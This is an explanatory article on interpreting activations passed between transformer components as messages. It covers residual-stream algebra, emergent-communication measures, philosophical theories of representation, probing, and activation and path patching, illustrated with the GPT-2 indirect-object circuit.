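# Interpreting the activations passed between parts of a neural network as messages

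## What are a model's parts, and what passes between them?

A neural network computes its output in stages, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Some of the numbers it uses, called weights, are fixed after training. It computes the others, called activations, anew for each input. In a large language model, the activations between two stages are lists of a few thousand numbers, one list for each word or fragment of a word in the text, and these lists are the only input to the later stages.

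Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often describe these activations in terms of communication. A message is an activation, or a set of activations, that one part of a model produces and another part takes as input. The part that produces it is the sender, and the part that computes with it is the receiver. The interface is the place in the computation where the message leaves the sender and enters the receiver. These terms help researchers ask what information a message carries and which parts of the model that information affects, which nobody can tell just by looking at the numbers. They don't require a layer to mean something by its output in the way a person means something by a sentence.

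### The parts of a transformer

A list of *d* numbers is a vector, which is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Networks often store information along directions in this space, and a direction usually involves many entries of the list. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the view that some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence that others do not. The dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. Multiplying by a matrix does this for many directions at once.

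Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the now standard account of the stream, which does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the current vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the layer's output.

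Two sorts of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information between positions. For a head at position *i*, with $x_i$ as the stream vector there, the computation runs

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j,$$

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

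The head scores each position up to and including *i* by comparing its key vector with a query vector from position *i*. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at position *i*. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head draws on, while the values and output matrix determine what it moves. The length of a query, $d_{\text{head}}$, is small compared with the width of the stream. In the original transformer, the stream has 512 dimensions and each of the eight heads in a layer works with 64.

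Feed-forward layers, or MLPs, act on each position separately. Each layer consists of many neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with one direction, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and adds that amount of another direction to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

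Because a head reads and writes so few dimensions, two heads can use the same stream without interfering with each other's information. Elhage and colleagues call the whole stream a communication channel, but "channel" has since gained a narrower and more useful meaning, the directions in activation space that a given sender can write to and a given receiver can read from. *Talking Heads*, a study of how two language models pass features between layers, found that earlier layers write into subspaces of very few dimensions, which later layers read.

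### The stream as a sum

Since every component only adds to the stream, the vector at any point equals the sum of everything written so far. In the notation of Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the vector that reaches a layer at position *i* is

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where emb is the token's embedding, pos is a vector for its position (some models handle position elsewhere and omit this term), and *c* runs over all the heads and feed-forward layers before that point. A receiver with reading matrix *R* computes $Rx_i$, and matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

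$$R x_i = R\,\mathrm{emb}(t_i) + R\,\mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_c R\,\Delta_c(i).$$

The receiver's input splits exactly into one term per writer. Suppose a neuron's reading direction picks up 0.4 from the embedding, 0.1 from the position vector, 1.9 from head A and −0.6 from head B. The neuron's input is the sum, 1.8, and it comes mostly from head A. Heads A and B are in the same layer, so they cannot influence each other, and without head A's output the input would be −0.1.

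An attention head computes each score as the dot product of a query and a key. Both are sums of contributions from earlier components, so the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of contributions, with one contribution from the position that attends and the other from the position it attends to.

Normalisation complicates this. Most current models rescale the stream vector each time a layer reads it, to keep activations at a workable scale. Elhage and colleagues show that everything in this operation except one division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which can be folded into the layer's weights. The division scales the whole vector by a single number, so for a given input the contributions still add up exactly. But that number depends on the whole vector, so if one part's output grows, the contributions of the other parts usually shrink. The original transformer instead rescales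 the stream itself after every addition, so its stream is not a plain sum of the parts' outputs.

The split also has limits that no choice of normalisation would remove. It ends at the receiver's first nonlinear step, because a neuron's output can't be divided uniquely among the writers as its input can. It identifies which part wrote a contribution, but the information may have come from elsewhere, since a head can copy what an earlier layer wrote at another position. It also requires the separate outputs, because the total alone does not determine its parts. This last limit is serious because the stream is crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, and their outputs must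 overlap. A layer's output stays in the stream unless another layer cancels it, and there are hints that some neurons and heads do this by writing the negative of what they read.

Several models of 2026 no longer have the single plain stream that this algebra describes. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the adoption of manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a scheme that carries several parallel streams per position. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where each sublayer applies

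$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^{\top} F_l\!\left(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\right).$$

Here $X_l$ stacks the four streams, $H^{\text{pre}}$ holds four reading weights, $H^{\text{post}}$ holds four writing weights, and $H^{\text{res}}$ is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the streams with one another. If one follows a single writer's output through this recursion to a later reader, the writing weights, the mixing matrices on the way and the reading weights multiply out to one number. The reader's input is therefore still a sum over writers:

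$$\text{input to reader } r = \sum_c w_{rc}\, \Delta_c .$$

In an ordinary transformer every $w_{rc}$ equals one, but in DeepSeek-V4-Flash the weights vary with the token. A typical sublayer effectively draws on about two of the four streams, fewer than the design allows, and the dominant stream changes with depth. Mixing matters mainly in the early layers. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off in layers 0 to 21, the model's perplexity on web text (a measure of how badly it predicts) rose by 41%. Switching it off in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity by 1.9%.

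Other designs reach a similar formula differently. The language model Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, which Su (2026) describes in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*. Each reader has a learned query that scores the earlier outputs, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. To save memory, Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, so each reader weights at most nine sources and all writers in a finished block share one weight. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that also widens the stream to four branches, but doesn't mix the branches and gives each sublayer an elementwise gate, which can scale every coordinate separately. In these models, one can still exactly split what a component reads into contributions from earlier components, after recording the weights or gates for the given input. But one can no longer compute a connection's strength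 from the two components' matrices alone.

### The interfaces

The simplest interface is a cut between two layers. If we cut a transformer after layer 10, the message is the set of stream vectors at that depth, one per position, which the literature also calls hidden states. The sender is the embedding and the first ten layers, and the receiver is the remaining layers and the unembedding. Each contains many components, and the same vector may hold information that layer 11 uses immediately and information that no component uses until the final prediction.

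The message between two attention heads is much smaller. It is the part of the earlier head's output that the later head reads from the stream. The later head can read it through its query, key or value, with different effects. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If B C occurred earlier in the text and B has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of C. In one version, a first-layer head at the position of C writes there that the preceding token was B. When B appears again, the second-layer head forms a query from it, finds a matching key at the position of C, and copies C. The first head's message enters through the key. In another version, the first head writes the position of the earlier B at the second B, and the second head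 uses this as its query to find the position that follows. Researchers compute composition scores from the weights to estimate how strongly two heads can connect through the query, key or value.

Some models consist of two networks, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, the encoder turns a source sentence into a sequence of vectors, one per source token, and this sequence is the message. The decoder has access to the source sentence only through cross-attention, which works like the attention described above except that the queries come from the decoder's stream and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. Each of the six decoder layers has a cross-attention sublayer with eight heads, so 48 heads receive the same message, each through its own matrices.

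Models that accept images usually insert image vectors into the language model's input instead of using cross-attention. A vision encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image. A projector, often just a matrix or a small feed-forward network, converts these to the width the language model expects, and the language model receives them in place of token embeddings. The message is the set of projected vectors, the sender is the vision encoder with its projector, and the receiver is the language model from its first layer upwards. Every layer of the language model transforms the image vectors further, whereas under cross-attention the encoder's output stays outside the decoder's stream and each decoder layer reads from that same output. Speech systems use both arrangements, and *Prepending or Cross-Attention for Speech-to-Text?* (2025) compares them.

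The last interface is between whole models. Systems of several language models, such as a planner and an executor, normally exchange text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods that pass internal state instead. Some send hidden states, while others send the key-value cache, which stores a transformer's key and value vectors for every token at every attention layer. The model fills this cache while it processes the prompt (the prefill phase), then adds one entry per layer for each token it generates (the decode phase), so it doesn't have to recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens. Inside a single model, the cache is already an interface between positions, because a new token's position can draw on earlier ones only through their keys and values. A second model that receives the cache can carry on as if it had processed the first model's context itself. A hidden state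 provides less, because it lacks the keys the receiver would need to attend to earlier tokens. The methods also differ in which of the receiver's layers they feed and in whether they prepend the message, add it to existing activations or let the receiver attend to it.

Liu argues for such messages partly because of their capacity. A single token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state with 4,096 entries has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. But the larger figure is an upper limit set by storage. It does not measure how much of the encoded information (what an observer could work out about the sender's state) is also used information (the part that changes what the receiver does).

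There are three kinds of evidence about any of these messages. The weights show which connections are possible, and Wang distinguishes the channels they permit from the messages actually sent on a given text. Decoding shows what someone can recover from the message, as when a simple classifier identifies a word's part of speech from a hidden state. Replacing or altering the message and then running the rest of the model shows what depends on it, and Barez and colleagues ask for such an intervention before they count a decoded concept as part of the mechanism.

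## Is a message's meaning what the sender puts in or what the receiver does with it?

Suppose a sender holds two independent fair bits, A and B, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability one half. It writes them into a vector along two perpendicular directions *u* and *v*, both of length one:

$$m = A\,u + B\,v .$$

The receiver computes and outputs $u \cdot m$, which equals A. A researcher trains a probe, a classifier that predicts some property from an activation. The probe recovers both bits without error, so the message holds two bits of encoded information. But the receiver's output changes only when the researcher flips A in the message, not when they flip B, so the used information is one bit.

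If the message means whatever it reveals about the sender's state, it means both bits, but if it means whatever it makes the receiver do, its meaning doesn't include B. Philosophers have defended versions of both answers, and machine learning researchers have developed ways to measure meaning in both senses.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separated the two sides for agents that learn from rewards and can send each other symbols. In their terms, an agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or on what it does. It shows positive listening if at least one message from another agent changes its behaviour. For an agent with policy π and observation *o*, there must be a message *m* such that

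$$\lVert \pi(o, 0) - \pi(o, m) \rVert > 0 ,$$

where 0 is a blank message and the distance is between the courses of action the agent would be expected to follow.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages even when no one receives them. Their agents played a simple game in which both saw both players' payoffs, exchanged a symbol each, and then acted at the same moment. The payoffs changed every round. In the version with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action (how much one reveals about the other) was 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, so the messages could not help anyone. The figure was still 0.198.

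The correlation arose because each agent computed its action and its message from the same hidden layers. Those layers learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so almost any output computed from them would correlate with the action. Even an untrained message output reached 0.171, while using separate networks for actions and messages lowered the figure to 0.028. Lowe and colleagues suspect that this can happen wherever the two outputs share layers. The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages, because they could predict the other player's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and message together.

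To measure listening, one can compare what the receiver does with what it would have done had the message been different. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the causal influence of a message *m* on a receiver in situation *s* as

$$c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a \mid m, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde m} p(a \mid \tilde m, s)\,p(\tilde m \mid s)\right].$$

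Here *a* is the receiver's action, and the sum is the receiver's average behaviour over the messages the sender might have sent instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ more. In the example with two bits, the receiver outputs A with certainty. Averaged over the alternative messages, each output has probability one half, so the influence is one bit. If only B varies between the alternatives, the influence is zero.

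Keeping *s* fixed matters. Suppose the receiver also has a switch, and outputs A when the switch is up and the opposite of A when it is down. If the switch is up half the time, A and the output are uncorrelated overall, although the output depends on A in every case. Lowe and colleagues criticise another measure, instantaneous coordination, for missing this kind of listening. They computed a version of causal influence for their own agents. In the smallest game, a message with no effect scores 1.386 on their scale, and the average score was 1.408.

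Jaques and colleagues rewarded senders for influencing receivers in two games about harvesting apples. The receivers learned only from the game's own reward, so training did not push them to respond to useless messages. A sender's influence exceeded its average on fewer than 10% of time steps. Averaging over a whole run can therefore make a message look unimportant when it is decisive at a few moments. Across 100 training set-ups, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

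### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meaning without a prior agreement in words. In the simplest one, the world is randomly in one of two states. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain when the receiver picks it. If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the right act, neither player can do better by changing alone. Swapping the two signals gives a second arrangement that works just as well, so nothing about a signal itself fixes its meaning. The same is true of a direction in activation space, which layers can use for different purposes in different models.

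Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), measures a signal's informational content by how far it shifts probabilities. In Lewis's simplest game, when both states are equally likely and the players coordinate perfectly, a signal raises the probability of one state from one half to one, and does the same for one of the receiver's acts. Because the signal's information about the state matches its effect on the act, this game gives no reason to prefer either as the meaning. Choosing between them requires games where the two differ.

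### Belief and behaviour

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) wanted to translate the vectors that trained agents send each other into English. They had no examples of the same message in both languages, so they needed another standard for when a vector and a phrase mean the same thing. They considered two. Under the semantic standard, a message's meaning is the belief it induces about the speaker's situation. Under the pragmatic standard, it is the behaviour it induces in the listener.

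Their example has three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides, and a large shape with few sides. The speaker has a word for each shape, but the listener's language has only "many" and "few". The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the speaker's shape. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but the listener then can't tell which lever to pull. The pragmatic translation is "few", which gives the listener a false belief about the shape but guarantees that they pull the correct lever.

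Andreas and colleagues chose belief, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. Write $x_a$ for what the speaker observes, $x_b$ for what the listener observes, and *z* for the message. The belief follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\,p(x_a', x_b)} .$$

A candidate translation *z′* then receives the score

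$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\big],$$

and the best translation has the lowest score. If the three shapes are equally likely, "hexagon" gives the hexagon probability one and "many" gives it one half, for a score of ln 2, or about 0.69. "Few" gives it probability zero, which makes the score infinite.

Defining meaning by the listener's belief still places some limits on behaviour. Andreas and colleagues prove that if every translation scores at most *D*, the listener's expected reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ compared with a listener who shares the speaker's language. The proof assumes a game with one message and one action, a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on the two observations and the action, and a listener who always picks the best action given the belief. Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance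 δ between the two beliefs to $\sqrt{D/2}$, and replacing one belief with the other changes any expected reward by at most δ. The proof uses this replacement twice, once to compare the two listeners' choices under the translated belief and once to return to the true one, so the total loss is at most 2δ, which is at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

This guarantee is weak unless the translation is very good. At *D* = 0.5 the bound already permits a loss of 1, the whole range of the reward, so we can't conclude anything about the hexagon from it. To limit the loss to 0.1, *D* must be no more than 0.005.

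The experiments compared belief matching with random translation and with a direct method that picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations. In games about identifying colours and birds, belief matching did best in both directions. A harder test used a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other must avoid a collision. A model of a human listener received a translated message and had to guess which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 50% with random translation and 45% with the direct method. It was right 77% of the time with untranslated human messages, and the agents reached 85% with their own messages. When an agent drove alongside a replayed human player, the average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.35 with random translation. Two agents driving together averaged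 1.93. In the driving game, belief matching recovers some of the messages' content but loses most of it.

The "belief" here is what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the sender's habits and the prior probabilities. Nobody measured it inside the receiver, and Andreas and colleagues accept that neither people nor their agents generally compute it explicitly. If the receiver were replaced by one that ignored every message, β would stay the same. For the vector with two bits, it would still assign certainty to both A and B. So the criterion measures encoded information, even though it is phrased in terms of a listener.

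### Information relative to a reader

Encoded information is easy to find, because almost anything carries information about its causes. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not anything uses it. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished this natural information from representation, which also requires the state carrying the information to play a role in a system's processing.

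In neural networks the trouble is worse, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between an activation and a property such as part of speech. Mutual information can't increase through processing, so a network's activations cannot contain more about the property than the input text does. They don't contain less either, if every sentence gets its own set of vectors. For a sentence *S*, a property *T* and the early language model BERT,

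$$I(T; S) = I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

By this measure, a perfect probe of BERT's vectors would show only how much of a sentence's grammar can be determined from the sentence itself, which is a fact about the language.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues showed that real probes don't measure the true amount of information. In six of eleven languages, the estimate of part-of-speech information was lower for BERT's vectors than for simple word vectors that ignore context. The true amount can't be lower, because one can work out the word from BERT's vector, but the probes had too little data to learn how. They concluded that researchers should try to define how easily a reader can extract information, instead of how much there is.

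Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a definition of this kind. It starts from a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the improvement in the best prediction available to that class:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[X](Y)] .$$

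The first term is the smallest average error without *X*, and the second is the smallest with it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything the plain text does, but a reader with neither the key nor unlimited computing power gets almost nothing from it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

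Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes. In the two-bit example, let *Y* be 1 when A and B differ and 0 otherwise. The message *m* determines *Y* completely, but under the definition's logarithmic error, the best linear classifier still gives each value of *Y* probability one half, as it would without *m*. If a later layer computes *Y* and writes it along a separate direction, a linear classifier gains a full bit of usable information about *Y*, although the layer has added no new information. Usable information therefore accounts for what a layer contributes when it passes on information from the text in a more convenient form.

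Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used the definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A representation that assigned each sentence a unique whole number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but would obviously be less useful. They also measured what a representation adds for a probe that already has something else, such as the word itself. In the language model ELMo, comparing each layer with the word vectors in the ordinary way suggested that part-of-speech information falls from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. When the probe had the word vector as well, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so most of what the model had learned from context was still accessible. What the receiver already has also matters for the agents of Lowe and colleagues, whose messages added almost nothing to the payoffs the receivers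 could already see.

The remaining choice is the class of readers. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that normally reads the activation, since this measures how much the component could use. Such a probe is a better stand-in than an arbitrary classifier, but it still doesn't establish what the component does use. The linear receiver in the example could use bit B with different weights, but its actual weights ignore B. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts an experiment by Elazar and colleagues that found the same gap in trained language models. They removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the task.

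### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a philosophical account of representation that combines the two views. Harding divides a network at some activation into an upstream encoder and a downstream decoder, and proposes that the activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

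A probe that succeeds on new inputs satisfies the information criterion. To test whether the system uses the information, researchers alter the activation so that probes become less certain about the chosen property but predict other properties roughly as before. The probes stand in for the decoder's own way of extracting the information, which nobody can observe directly. If the system used the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about number makes the two equally likely, that is evidence that the model used it. If the model switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has disturbed something else. Activation patching is easier to carry out but less selective, because it usually replaces everything the activation carries.

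Harding's test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation and check whether the model's error disappears. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If a researcher changes the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and BERT then accepts the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word. Harding presents these tests as ideals that experiments can only approximate, since nobody can check every plausible probe or control for every other property.

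Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects Harding's third criterion, that correct representation should help explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman replies that success also depends on how the system uses the representation. For example, someone holding a correct map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine by staying on them. Yetman instead requires that the information be exploitable, that it enable robust behaviour related to the represented property, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour.

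The objection weakens Harding's test more than the criterion itself. The faulty map still misrepresents the side streets, and Harding allows that an incorrect representation won't always harm performance. But correcting those streets wouldn't help the driver on the highway, so the test would miss the error. Harding could answer that the map represents only highways for that driver's task. Yetman thinks this concedes too much, because we say that someone has a map in order to explain many different journeys.

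### A receiver that misreads, and two that disagree

The upside-down map is a problem for any view that puts meaning entirely in the receiver. Suppose the task is to output A, and someone reverses the sign of the receiver's reading direction and shifts its threshold, so that it outputs 1 when A is 0 and 0 when A is 1. The message still encodes A and still has one bit of causal influence, but the receiver is wrong every time. If meaning were just what the receiver does, the message would now mean the opposite, and the receiver would be responding to it correctly. To call this a misreading, we need a standard other than the receiver's current behaviour.

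Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), bases a signal's content on its history. On this account, the content is roughly the condition that had to hold for the receiver's normal response to succeed, in the past cases that explain why sender and receiver still work this way. A honeybee's dance is about where the nectar is, because flying in the indicated direction helped the hive when there was nectar there. A bee that flies the wrong way has misread the dance. Shea, another philosopher, also ties content to a task, and holds that processes such as natural selection and learning can establish that task. Shea also requires the internal state to have some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, so the sender's side contributes too.

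For a neural network, training can supply the history. If the sender and receiver were trained together to output A and somebody later reversed the receiver's weights, the receiver misreads the message. The same weights would be correct if the two had been trained together on a task that rewarded the opposite of A. Whether the receiver is in error therefore depends on which task counts. Harding points out that this choice isn't obvious for language models, which are trained in several stages with different objectives and then prompted to perform tasks they weren't trained on.

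Defining a message's meaning as the behaviour it induces causes a different problem when the message has several receivers, as the encoder output does in the original transformer. Suppose one receiver uses the information that a subject is plural to choose "are" over "is", and another uses it to choose "they" over "it" in the next sentence. Under this definition, the message has two unrelated meanings, but both choices depend on one property of the subject, and both will be wrong if the encoder gets that property wrong. Only an account that includes what the sender encodes can explain why they go wrong together. This favours Yetman's demand that a representation explain behaviour across tasks.

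What the sender encodes doesn't determine which receivers respond to it. If the first example had a second receiver that read B and ignored A, bit B would be used information, even though the sender and the message were the same. A researcher who tested only the first receiver and deleted B as unused would break the second. Use is therefore a relation between a message and a particular receiver, including when that receiver is a separate language model.

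## How can one test whether a receiver uses a message?

To find out whether a receiver uses a message, researchers change the message, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run.

### Activation patching

A language model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A contrasting prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt (the clean run), stores its activations, and then runs the model on the contrasting prompt. In a third run, the researcher uses the contrasting prompt again but replaces the activation at one chosen place with the one from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that place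 as usual.

The output measure is often the logit difference *L*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is positive when the model prefers "Mary". To compare different places in the model, one can divide the change by the whole gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{contrast}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{contrast}}} .$$

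Suppose *L* is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the contrasting run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75, so patching this one activation closes three quarters of the gap.

That result is evidence about whether the activation is sufficient for the answer. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces the activation with the one from the contrasting run. Suppose *L* then falls only from 3 to 2.4, a tenth of the gap. An activation can be nearly sufficient but hardly necessary if another part of the model writes the same information, because either copy is enough. If the receiver needs two messages together, removing either ruins the answer, but restoring only one may have no effect.

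Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, scored removal and restoration separately. They gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts with 200 copies of two symbols in varying proportions, and measured how the proportion shifted its preference between two answer words. With one ordering of the symbols, setting a single head's output to zero removed 91% of this shift, and inserting the head's average output from the opposite condition reproduced the shift with a score of 97%. With the reverse ordering, a set of twelve heads scored only 66% on removal and 76% on restoration. Li and colleagues warn that removal may merely disrupt the model, and that successful restoration doesn't prove the chosen heads could produce the shift alone, since the rest of the model keeps running.

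The test's result also depends on the replacement. Suppose a head writes 5 along some direction when the repeated name comes first and 7 when it comes second, and the receiver checks whether the value is above 6. Zero is far outside the receiver's normal range, and the receiver will respond as if it were a strong signal that the name came first. Using the mean, 6, removes the variation and keeps the constant part, although 6 itself never occurs. A value resampled from another input is always a normal 5 or 7, but it may give the receiver wrong information instead of none. It is then a mismatched message, which is well formed but made for a different example. Researchers can run the same test with a whole cache passed between two models.

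Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeros gave noisy results on the Mary-and-John task, so they used means instead. They took the means from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Means over the original sentences would have kept everything those sentences share, including the fact that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task.

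### Isolating one sender and one receiver

Changing a head's output by δ adds δ to the input of every later part that reads the residual stream at that position. Some of those parts then change their own outputs, which changes the inputs of others. A large effect on the answer therefore shows that at least one receiver depends on the head, but not which one.

Path patching restricts the change to the route from one chosen sender to one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced it in this form:

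1. Run the model on an original and a contrasting prompt, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal, but give the receiver the recorded input. Let everything after it respond.
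4. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route through a third head. Feed-forward layers still recompute their outputs, so the "direct" route from one head to another can pass through them. The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the final stream vector that determines the output.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, picks the right name in a task they called indirect object identification. The model ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. In their account, the model finds the name that occurs twice, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name. They discovered these steps by working backward from the output.

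Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), called name-mover heads, had the strongest positive effect along the direct route to the output. At the last position, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the stream vector at a name's position, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

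Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, since the query determines where a head attends. Using path patching, they found four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from the last position to the second "John". When they replaced these heads' message to the name movers with one from a contrasting sentence, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

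This message could contain the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate them, the researchers took the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names reversed the position and kept the repeated name the same. Putting random names in the same places kept the position and made the name irrelevant. Combining such changes gave these average logit differences:

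| Name information | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model score the wrong name higher on average, while reversing the name alone was not. Both kinds of information therefore count as used, but position has the larger effect. The position seems to be relative, because adding text before the sentence did not change the result.

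The inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so something must already have written the first one's position there. Path patching into the inhibition heads' values found four heads. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John". Replacing all four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name's position was changed had at least 88% of the effect of replacing the inhibition heads' outputs. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8%. These heads therefore pass on a pointer to the first "John" and hardly anything about which name it is. *Talking Heads* later found that the inhibition heads' message to the name movers fits into very few dimensions of the stream.

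The induction heads show why the receiver matters. They normally help predict that a repeated sequence will continue, but here the inhibition heads use their output to locate a name, which nobody could have learned from the induction heads' usual behaviour.

The full circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the logit difference when the output of every other head was replaced by its mean. Based on the circuit, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more errors if the other name was repeated as well. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The account is still incomplete, because a search for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit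 and the whole model differently found a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. The researchers also did not explain the feed-forward layers, although the model fails if all but the first are removed.

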